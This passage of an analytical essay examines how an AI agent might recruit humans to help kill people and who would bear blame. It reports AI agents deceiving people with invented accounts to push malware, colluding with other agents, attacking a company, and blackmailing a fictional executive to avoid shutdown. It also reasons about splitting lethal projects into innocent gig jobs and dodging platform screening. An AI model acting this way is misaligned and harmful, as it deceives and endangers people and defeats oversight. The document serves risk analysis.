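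People who take these jobs may also not be paid. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did what the listing required and sent proof, but never heard back or was paid.

The workers' interest looks more genuine than the demand for them. A listing for bulk email accounts attracted 87 applications, and a request for help with one-time login codes attracted 79. Some applicants may not have recognised the likely fraud, while others probably chose not to think about it. These figures count applications rather than completed jobs, and creating fake accounts is far less serious than killing. Still, an agent with money is unlikely to lack applicants for a job that looks ordinary.

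### Splitting a project into innocent jobs

Suppose a project to kill people consists of 20 jobs, and nobody would agree to the project as a whole. An AI agent can advertise each job separately without mentioning the killing. One worker collects a parcel, another rents a van and a third takes a photograph. Because they don't know what the jobs are for, their unwillingness to kill doesn't stop them from helping.

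*The AI Criminal Mastermind* compares this to a heist film in which only the planner knows the whole plan. On RentAHuman, workers see a task's description but not its purpose, and two people on the same project never have to meet.

Human organisers have used the same technique to kill. In February 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said that men had hired them to play pranks for a hidden-camera show and had rehearsed with them. Malaysian prosecutors later dropped the murder charge against one woman and let the other plead guilty to a lesser offence. If the women were telling the truth, a person can carry out a killing without knowing it. But the plot also depended on several men who knew its purpose and dealt with the women in person, and it killed only one man.

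A larger project is harder to split up, because the agent has to make all the pieces fit together. If the project needs all 20 jobs to go right, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the project has a 36 per cent chance of success. Hiring two workers for every job would raise that to 95 per cent, provided the agent could tell which of them had done the work properly, but it would also double the number of people who might notice something suspicious.

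Mistakes are harder to correct when helpers don't know the plan. A knowing helper who sees that two parts don't fit can work out what the plan requires and fix the problem, but an unwitting helper can only follow instructions, including wrong ones. The agent must also check work that it can't see. YeckehZaare found that 37 per cent of the tasks on RentAHuman required photographs as proof and 31 per cent required proof of identity. These requirements help the agent catch careless work, but they also leave records and may make a worker wonder what the job is for.

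Platforms could screen out some harmful requests. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that would have flagged 52 of their 303 listings with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after studying those listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The rules also look mainly for signs of fraud, such as requests to create accounts, and an advert for someone to collect a parcel contains no such signs. A platform could compare all the jobs that one client posts, but an agent might use several accounts or platforms.

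Some jobs are hard to disguise, however the agent words them. A courier may not know what is in a crate, but the specialist who made the contents probably does. Suppliers of dangerous materials may ask who the buyer is and what the materials are for. Workers in the jobs that require the most skill are therefore often the most likely to realise what is going on. An agent could avoid this by doing the skilled part itself, but the laboratory trial with beginners suggests that in mid-2025 AI advice did not make up for missing experience.

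### Two people who grew suspicious

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, learned by accident how people respond when an AI agent tries to deceive them. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

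In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent needed approval from the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, so it invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent, posing as a user, wrote, "I don’t think your warning is fair," according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). It then posed as a second user to defend the first. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his judgement. He ran the code in an isolated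 environment, used Claude to help him examine it, and concluded he had been right. The maintainer rejected the change.

The agent had concealed what the code was for and the maintainer refused out of suspicion, so the case is not evidence of whether he would have helped knowingly. Demir and the maintainer could also inspect the code, an advantage most hired workers lack. A courier with a sealed crate, for example, has much less to go on. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

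The runs provide little evidence of how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use, because AISI deliberately gave them open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise seem impossible to complete as intended. AISI could not tell how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people. That uncertainty matters for judging the agent's intentions, but not whether people would fall for the deception.

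As in the Hugging Face attack, the agents also got help from one another. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

Unwitting help is probably the easiest kind of human help for an AI to obtain. The evidence that an AI could obtain it is good for single, ordinary jobs but much weaker for a long project in which many jobs have to fit together. An AI planning to kill a hundred people might need to hide only a few revealing steps, but a plan to kill millions would probably contain many more.

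### Persuading people who know

A knowing helper has to agree to the plan. The strongest evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human who tried to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

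The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, while ordinary members of the public raised it by 4.7. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Training the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

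The AI's advantage over the trained debaters disappeared when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. It seems to have won mainly by presenting more information, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under those limits. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An agent that needed to mislead someone could therefore make things up without becoming much less persuasive, at least until that person checked.

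In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity, and others to an AI. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The rest of the AI's lead came from donors giving larger amounts. Someone recruiting an accomplice depends more on increasing the share of people who agree, because joining is a yes-or-no decision.

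Donating is very different from helping to kill. Giving away 21 pence of an unexpected bonus is legal and costs almost nothing, and most people already approve of helping children. The participants had also signed up for a paid survey and expected to have a conversation. A person who knowingly helps with a massacre risks prison, acts against one of most people's strongest moral beliefs, and may have to stay convinced for weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give after four and a half months.

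Among people who had opposed the policy they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI could therefore reverse opinions as well as strengthen them. But many people have no firm views on policy questions, and 14 minutes of arguments may be enough to persuade them. It doesn't follow that similar arguments would change a belief that killing is wrong.

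An AI doesn't have to persuade the average person. If one person in 100,000 would knowingly help, an agent that approached a million people would find ten. But if one in a thousand of the others reported the approach, the police would receive about a thousand reports. The agent would do better to look for people who already wanted to kill. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he meant to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and it encouraged him.

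### Giving and following dishonest orders

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people giving orders to machines, which is the reverse of an AI recruiting people. Participants privately watched ten rolls of a die and earned between one and six US cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways.

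| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | 95 per cent |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | 75 per cent |
| They chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from | 50 per cent |
| They set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | 15 per cent |

The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, gave very similar results even though people could choose whether to use the machine. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without spelling it out. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they were not clearly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than a human, so the vagueness of the instructions may matter more than whether a machine receives them.

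These results are more relevant to the user than to anyone the agent hires. A person who would never order a killing might give an agent a goal and avoid asking how it would achieve it. But the experiments involved a few cents, and people may be much more careful when lives are at stake.

Köbis and colleagues also tested who would carry out the instructions. They paid 975 people to act as agents in the die game and offered them more money if they complied. Across this game and a similar one about tax evasion, human agents followed about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while AI models followed about 60 to 95 per cent. This supports the view that AI could replace people who would refuse. However, explicitly forbidding the models to misreport the rolls made them much less compliant. The newest of them came out in 2024, so today's models may behave differently.

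Most of the human agents refused to cheat even though refusing cost them money. But refusals achieve little if one willing person is enough, as happened when Nixon ordered the firing of the Watergate prosecutor. If each person independently has a one in four chance of complying, someone who asks eight people has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one who will. The chance of finding someone willing to kill would be far lower.

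Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the 1960s come closer to violence. An experimenter told participants to give another man what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the experimenter was in the room, 26 of 40 participants went to the highest level. When he gave his orders by telephone, nine did, and some of the others pretended to give stronger shocks than they did. An AI agent also gives its orders from a distance, and it lacks the authority of a scientist at a famous university. The experimenter had also assured participants that the shocks would cause no permanent damage, so even those who obeyed had not agreed to kill.

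It would therefore probably be hard for an AI to get strangers to knowingly help with mass killing. No experiment has shown an AI persuading an ordinary person to do so. The men of Battalion 101 and the members of Aum Shinrikyo did knowingly help to kill, but they belonged to groups with leaders they knew and comrades around them. A government or sect that used AI could still draw on that kind of loyalty. An AI agent messaging strangers would have to build that loyalty first, or find the few people who need no persuading.

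### Threats

There is less direct evidence about coercion. In AISI's exercise, the agent used deception and pressure but did not threaten anyone. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models worked for a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of the runs. An AI may therefore attempt blackmail, at least in a scenario designed to elicit it. But the executive was fictional, so the tests can't show whether a real person would give in.

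People sometimes help to kill when they are threatened. In October 1990 the Provisional IRA, a paramilitary group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, took the families of three men hostage and forced the men to drive bombs to army posts. Six soldiers and one of the drivers died. The threats worked because armed men were guarding the families, so coercing each driver required several other people who knowingly took part.

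An AI agent without such allies could threaten only what it can do remotely, such as publishing private messages or emptying a bank account. Few people would help kill a hundred others to keep an affair secret, and those threatened could go to the police, since no gunman would be standing over their family. Cotra's suggestion that an AI might coerce a few hundred essential workers has the same weakness. The AI would have to watch the workers and be able to hurt them, which would take robots or human guards.

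Blackmail is more likely to work when it demands a small favour whose purpose the victim doesn't know. A frightened employee might hand over a password or leave a door unlocked, for example. An AI could also threaten thousands of people at once at very little cost, and concentrate on those who paid or obeyed. But anyone who receives a threat knows that someone is doing something wrong, which they wouldn't know from an advert for a delivery driver.

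## Whether such harm could be purely machine-caused

Suppose an AI agent kills a hundred people without hiring, deceiving or threatening anybody. Calling the deaths purely machine-caused could mean that no human did anything to bring them about once the agent was running, that the agent is to blame, or that no human is to blame. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false, so a human could be to blame even if nobody contributed to the deaths once the agent was running. Some readers would still conclude that nobody was to blame, because news reports would probably say that a machine had done it.

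A soldier who buries a landmine on the path to a school is to blame if a child steps on it years later, even though he did nothing further. Similarly, nobody directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so whether anyone at OpenAI deserves blame depends on what its staff did beforehand.

A machine's guilt would not clear the humans involved. If a woman pays a man to murder her business partner, the man could have refused, and he is fully to blame for the murder. She is also to blame, and his guilt does not reduce hers. A user who told an AI agent to kill would be in the same position as the woman, even if the agent could be as guilty as a hired killer.

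In the version of the hypothetical case with contractors, dozens of humans contribute to the deaths. Still, no human would be to blame if the contractors, the user and the developer all took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect anything. The agent might not be to blame either. Anyone who claims that no human is to blame therefore has to show what the people involved controlled and what they could have known.

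### Machines that their makers cannot predict

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave the argument that most later writers start from. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot pet learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a small child.

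1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so its manufacturer and operator can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast, has more information than its operator, or is meant for places where there is no expert.
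4. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.
5. Society can't do without these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. Society therefore faces a growing amount of harm for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought that programmers were gradually losing control. A programmer can check and correct every line of an ordinary program, but training a neural network produces a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so the programmer has to test the network to find out what it has learned. If the machine keeps learning while people use it, those tests go out of date, and some mistakes are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error.

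Today's language models only partly fit this description. Most stop learning when training ends, although an agent may keep notes and will meet situations that nobody tested. Still, the premise about prediction has held up well. OpenAI apparently did not foresee that hundreds of its agents would organise an attack on another company.

It is harder to accept that people who can't predict a machine's actions are not responsible for the results. A driver may be too drunk to control his car when he hits someone, but we blame him because he was sober when he started drinking and knew he would be driving home. Philosophers call this tracing. A person can be responsible for something outside their control if it resulted from an earlier choice they did control and they could have foreseen that kind of harm. The driver didn't need to know whom he would hit. By the same reasoning, a developer who releases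 an agent knowing it is unpredictable is responsible for the risk.

Matthias saw part of this objection. He allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls this "a different point", although it is the main point for mass harm. In another footnote he dismisses statistics about how reliable such machines are overall, because they don't guarantee that any particular machine will work. But blame doesn't require such certainty. If a developer runs a million copies of an agent, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody this year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. The developer can't know which copy it will be, but it can foresee that a death is likely.

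Society may be unable to do without learning machines in medical diagnosis and traffic control, which are among Matthias's examples, but that doesn't show that a particular company had to release a particular agent when it did, with the safeguards it then had. The size of the possible harm matters too. Better lifts are worth half an hour's wait, but few people would accept a serious chance of a hundred deaths to get them.

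### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for someone else. Sparrow argues that there is nobody we should put on trial for the attack.

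1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because her orders influence the weapon but don't determine what it attacks.
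4. The machine is not responsible. We could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and it can't suffer in the way that punishment requires.
5. Since nobody is responsible, it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes too many decisions for a commander to control him but doesn't understand enough to deserve the blame.

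In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise about the officer. He argues that commanders can have enough control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm to be responsible for it, and that a superior can be responsible because she is in command. The officer in Sparrow's example decides whether to send the aircraft, even though she does not choose the target.

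Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would give the victims' relatives someone to question and the signer good reason to be careful. But a person can agree to take the blame without deserving it. If a general had signed for a weapon that she had no power to delay or withdraw, punishing her for a massacre would look like scapegoating.

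Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers helps his critics as much as it helps him. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The court did not need to show that he controlled each shot they fired, but he was not on trial for the killings they carried out. Sparrow could likewise say that an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon is to blame for deploying it but not for the massacre.

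Much of the dispute depends on whether that distinction matters. It might matter a great deal to a judge choosing a sentence, but somebody who wrongly risked a hundred lives is still to blame for something serious. Sparrow himself concludes that using these weapons is wrong, so an officer who understood his argument and used one anyway could hardly cite it in her defence.

Other critics dispute his remaining premises. Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that a just war requires an individual who is responsible for every death. They think the test is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. If they are right, armies may sometimes use autonomous weapons even when nobody is responsible for a particular death. Their argument does little to defend a company whose AI agent kills civilians in peacetime, because those civilians had not accepted the risks of war.

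*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's idea of a machine that makes its own decisions but bears no responsibility for them. The case of child soldiers suggests that the idea is at least coherent, because they too make decisions without being fully responsible for them. It is less clear whether a machine could be in the same position, because we don't know whether an AI agent has a mind of its own, as we know a child does.

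### Could an AI be to blame?

Sparrow holds that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. A woman who hires a killer is a counterexample, because she is to blame for the murder even though the killer acts freely. But she asked for the killing, so she is more like a user who sets out to kill than a developer who wanted nobody to die. The developer's responsibility depends on the risk it took.

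In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List describes how an AI might become blameworthy. He compares AI systems to companies and states. A company can pursue a policy that we can't fully attribute to any of its employees. List treats a company as an agent because it has something like beliefs and desires and can act on them, and he thinks a sufficiently autonomous AI would be an agent for the same reason.

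Agency is not enough for blame, since a dog is an agent with beliefs and desires but is not morally responsible for what it does. On List's account, an AI would also need to be able to make moral judgements and respond to them, have access to the relevant information, and control what it did. He thinks such an AI is at least conceivable. Until one exists, he would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes uses only if somebody had agreed beforehand to accept liability.

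The Hugging Face agents show how hard List's conditions are to apply. Most of the active ones joined the attack even though they had recognised that it was unethical. A person who did that would be more to blame than one who saw nothing wrong. But an agent may write that an attack is unethical only because its training data contain many similar sentences. We would also need to know whether the agents could have acted on that judgement, and nobody has a reliable test for this.

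Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, conclude that companies are the wrong model for AI. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, points out that a company is made up of its members, some of whom accept responsibility for it when they take up their posts, while nobody has the same relationship to an AI agent. Blaming a company also has practical effects, because it has managers who can change its policies and money to pay victims. An AI agent has money of its own only if the law lets it, which is a question of legal personhood.

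Even if AI agents can be responsible in the way companies can, blaming an agent does not reduce any blame its developer and user deserve. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that certain organised groups can be responsible over and above their individual members. But if a company is guilty of poisoning a river, the director who approved the dumping is still guilty too.

### Wanting someone to punish

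A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian is usually responsible in the causal, moral and legal senses at once. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that when a robot causes the injury, no single party may be responsible in all three senses. Insurance or a rule that makes the manufacturer pay regardless of fault can still compensate the victim, but there may be no one who deserves to go to prison.

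Danaher thinks people will look for such a person anyway. Anthropologists have found punishment in every human society. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they tend to match the punishment to how wrong the act was. Danaher argues that as robots cause more harm, people will want to punish the robots or those associated with them, but neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it. He calls the result a retribution gap.

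Tracing casts doubt on the claim that the makers won't deserve punishment. Danaher accepts that people can deserve punishment for reckless indifference or gross negligence as well as for intentional harm. A developer who knew that an agent might kill on a large scale, and released it without a good reason for taking that risk, would be reckless, so there would be somebody to punish. But he holds that ordinary negligence is not enough. If an engineer at a careful company misread one test result and a hundred people died, his standard would leave the public with nobody to punish. Prosecutors might then be tempted to treat an ordinary mistake as gross negligence.

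Some philosophers doubt that an unmet wish to punish is a serious problem. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions the moral intuitions behind the wish. In a later article, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare people from making it. This argument may be attractive when a hospital has too few beds, but it has little appeal when an agent has massacred people whom nobody needed to harm.

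Peter Königs (2022) challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they matter, and concludes that they need not be a problem. Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This disagreement may be partly about words. Gaps also matter practically in cases of mass harm, because a company whose managers expect to escape blame has less reason to spend money on precautions. Königs could answer that fines and compensation would also make the company careful. But no company could pay for a million deaths, and nobody could collect compensation after extinction.

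### Dropping the idea of a gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. He thinks the process of holding someone responsible is flexible enough to adapt to new kinds of entity. We might, for example, demand an explanation from an AI system and correct its behaviour without deciding whether it deserves to suffer. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the debate to older disagreements about responsibility, including disagreements about the importance of attitudes such as resentment. Someone who thinks blame requires a target that can feel guilt will find a gap in many cases where Tigard finds none.

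Tigard's proposal would have us ask the machine to account for itself, but it leaves open whether the people who built or used it are to blame. After a hundred deaths, an agent's answers could help investigators, who would still need to ask the company why it released the agent.

Recent work has tried to replace the concept of a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, in *Artificial agents* (2024), recommend thinking instead about "control gaps", in which people have less control over a machine than they morally ought to have. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the usual concept defective and divides it into two, one about knowledge and the other about misaligned control. Thinking about control is useful for mass harm because people can look for missing control before anyone has died. If a company can't stop an agent it is about to release, its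 managers have a duty to fix that now, whether or not they would be to blame for later harm.

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people are involved, even if the machine is fairly predictable. Constantinescu and Kaptein (2025) emphasise this for large language models, which many people at different levels of many organisations build and use.

### Blame that falls on the wrong party

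The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the term "moral outsourcing" for blaming a technology instead of the people who make or use it. For example, people complain that robots are taking their jobs, although employers decided to buy the robots. A company whose agent had killed people would have an obvious interest in announcing that "the AI went rogue". That might be an accurate description of the agent's behaviour, but it would leave out who had released the agent and what they knew.

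This objection doesn't refute Matthias or Sparrow, who both argue, rather than assume, that the humans lack control. But it gives reason to examine the evidence for that claim carefully, especially when the evidence comes from the company. For example, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could say much more about what the agents did than about OpenAI's earlier decisions.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another way blame can be misplaced. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

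One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Much of the public blame fell on them. Elish doesn't deny their mistakes, but she points out that automation had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand, and that they suddenly had to do it in an emergency.

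A similar pattern followed a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Police concluded that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Accident investigators had also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to supervise its drivers. Vasquez was probably at fault, but so were people at Uber.

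A contractor who delivered a crate for an AI agent that was trying to kill people would be in an even worse position than Vasquez. The police could find him within hours, and he might be the only person they could place at the scene. The user might be anonymous and the developer in another country. If the contractor knew nothing, a claim that no human was to blame would at least protect him, but it would also protect the user and the developer, who may have had far more control and knowledge than he did.

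### Two ways of sorting AI catastrophes

Two taxonomies sort AI catastrophes by the people or systems behind them. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a series of questions about the AI's creators.

1. Is one group primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm belongs under diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major effect on society? If not, the effect was bigger than expected.
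3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, the effect was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend harm? If they expected a risk but intended no harm, they were wilfully indifferent.
5. If they did intend harm, were they acting for a state? The answer separates weapons made by states from weapons made by criminals.

Critch and Russell illustrate diffusion of responsibility with the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market. They also imagine a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Each company automates because its competitors do. Eventually the web no longer needs humans, and it uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. Nobody intends this, and no single company could have prevented it.

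Even the flash crash may have been partly a person's fault. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation, but experts dispute how much he contributed to the crash. Investigators who assume that nobody is at fault may stop looking too early, while those determined to find one culprit may exaggerate that person's part in a harm that many companies made possible.

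*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. It classifies them by who, if anyone, intended to kill. The five classes are no intent, intent by states, by other institutions, by individuals, and by AI itself. An event that fits more than one class goes into the earliest in that order. An intent to kill only some people also counts if nearly everyone dies as a result, which the paper compares to the legal doctrine of transferred intent.

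Neither taxonomy was designed for an event that kills a hundred people, but both can be extended to cover the three versions of the hypothetical case. The table assumes that the user gave the agent an innocent task.

| Version | Critch and Russell | Critch and Tsimerman |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Bigger than expected, worse than expected or wilful indifference, depending on what the developer expected | AI, if the agent intended to kill; no intent, if the deaths were a side effect |
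| Unwitting contractors | The same | The same |
| One knowing helper | The same | Individuals, if the helper wanted people to die; otherwise as above |

Critch and Tsimerman note that the earlier taxonomy does not depend on the number of humans involved, and the number has little effect in theirs either. The classification stays the same with forty innocent contractors, but it can change if even one helper wants people to die. If the user wanted the deaths, all three versions would count as intentional killing by an individual, whatever the agent intended.

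Critch and Tsimerman's own example of killing by AI involves many human helpers. An AI sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company, who is bribed and frightened into handing over the code of a more powerful system. Many people then side with the AIs in a world war, and years later the AIs exterminate the survivors. The authors class this as killing by AI because no human intended to wipe out humanity. But the people who fought in the war did intend to kill, and the AIs' victory led to the extermination. Under the authors' rule about intending to kill only some people, the scenario might belong in an earlier class.

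We can't tell from either classification who deserves blame. Critch and Tsimerman's class for harm without intent could include both a company that took every precaution and one that ignored its own safety team. Critch and Russell separate those two companies, but their questions are about the AI's creators, so their classification can miss a guilty helper or user.

### An agent that kills years later

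The claim that no human is to blame is most plausible when the developer was careful and the harm happens long after release. Imagine a developer that spends two years testing an agent, pays outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour, publishes the remaining risks and builds in a way to shut the agent down. The agent works well for nine years. In the tenth year, without being asked or helped by anyone, it kills a hundred people after hiding its plan from everyone who monitored it.

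An investigator would first ask whether anyone had failed to act. Someone with the power to switch the agent off may have ignored evidence that agents of its type were dangerous. If there was no such evidence, the developer's blame depends on what it had reason to believe when it released the agent.

If the developer's tests had indicated a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass killing, and the agent's only benefit was to save office workers some typing, the precautions would not excuse the release. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd is reckless even if he has cleaned the gun carefully. But if there was good evidence that the risk was tiny, and the agent was likely to save thousands of lives, it would be hard to find anyone at fault. It is similarly hard to fault engineers who design a bridge well, even though they know that bridges occasionally collapse.

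Even then, the agent differs from a bridge because it planned the deaths. Under Himmelreich's definition, which List adopts, a responsibility gap exists when an entity does something that a human would be responsible for doing, but nobody is fully responsible for it. If the agent can't be blamed, the careful developer's case seems to meet that definition. It is probably the best example of a real gap, but only if the developer had good evidence that the agent was safe.

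A developer may have no reliable estimate of the risk, but that alone doesn't excuse it, because it knew it lacked one when it chose to release the agent. The possible scale of the harm also matters. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of a hundred. Precautions adequate for an agent that could kill only a few people may be far from adequate for one that could kill millions.

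Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice gets harder as time passes. Manuel Vargas, in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), describes Jeff, who as a teenager deliberately turns himself into a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. Years later, as a manager, he is needlessly cruel when he dismisses some employees. He seems to be to blame, but his teenage self could hardly have foreseen those dismissals. A scientist who published a training method long before anyone built capable agents may have been equally unable to foresee what others would do with it. A company that releases an agent after the incidents of 2026 can much less plausibly claim that it could not have foreseen how others would use it.

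Luck creates a further difficulty for tracing. Suppose two developers release equally risky agents with equal care, and only one of the agents kills. If the developers deserve equal blame, the deaths add nothing to the blame each already deserved at release. If the unlucky developer deserves more, its blame depends partly on events it did not control. Philosophers disagree about which view is right, and anyone who relies on tracing has to choose between them.

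Defenders of the responsibility gap have to show that nobody made a reckless or careless decision before the harm. Showing that the agent acted on its own isn't enough. Critics have to explain why a developer that took a reasonable risk, with good evidence and every reasonable precaution, would be to blame for a massacre it didn't want and couldn't have prevented. They could accept that nobody is to blame in such a case. This would concede little while developers lack good evidence about how likely their agents are to kill, because the case requires that evidence.

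## How blame divides among human helpers

An AI agent hires 200 contractors for a project that kills a hundred people. Three of them know what the project is for. Twenty suspect that something is badly wrong, because the client pays ten times the usual rate and won't say what is in the crates, but they don't ask. Another 175 do ordinary jobs, such as cleaning a warehouse or photographing a street, and have no reason to suspect anything. The agent blackmails the remaining two with their private messages. One, a technician, knows that people will die, while the other, a caretaker, knows only that somebody wants a gate left unlocked.

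In the massacre considered here, 200 helpers could be blamed, and nearly all of them can truthfully say that they did one small job. If a massacre had no helpers, there might be nobody to blame.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. They would also work badly here, because the agent in charge may not be capable of deserving blame, and blaming the whole group would condemn 175 people who did nothing wrong.

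Thompson would judge each person separately. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he holds people responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses them only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. By this test, the three who know are responsible and the 175 are not.

The twenty can't plead ignorance if they chose not to find out. Thompson also says that an executive need not have predicted a particular worker's mistake to be responsible for it, so long as he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By the same standard, a driver is responsible for the deaths if serious violence was a likely explanation for the secrecy. If smuggled cigarettes were far more likely, he may be responsible only for helping a smuggler. Braham and van Hees call it fragmented responsibility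 when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. They argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that philosophers are too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible for what a group brings about.

The driver might add that if he had refused, the agent would have hired someone else. Thompson replies that any replacement could say the same. If this excused one driver, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible for the delivery even though one of them chose to make it.

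### Doing one's part

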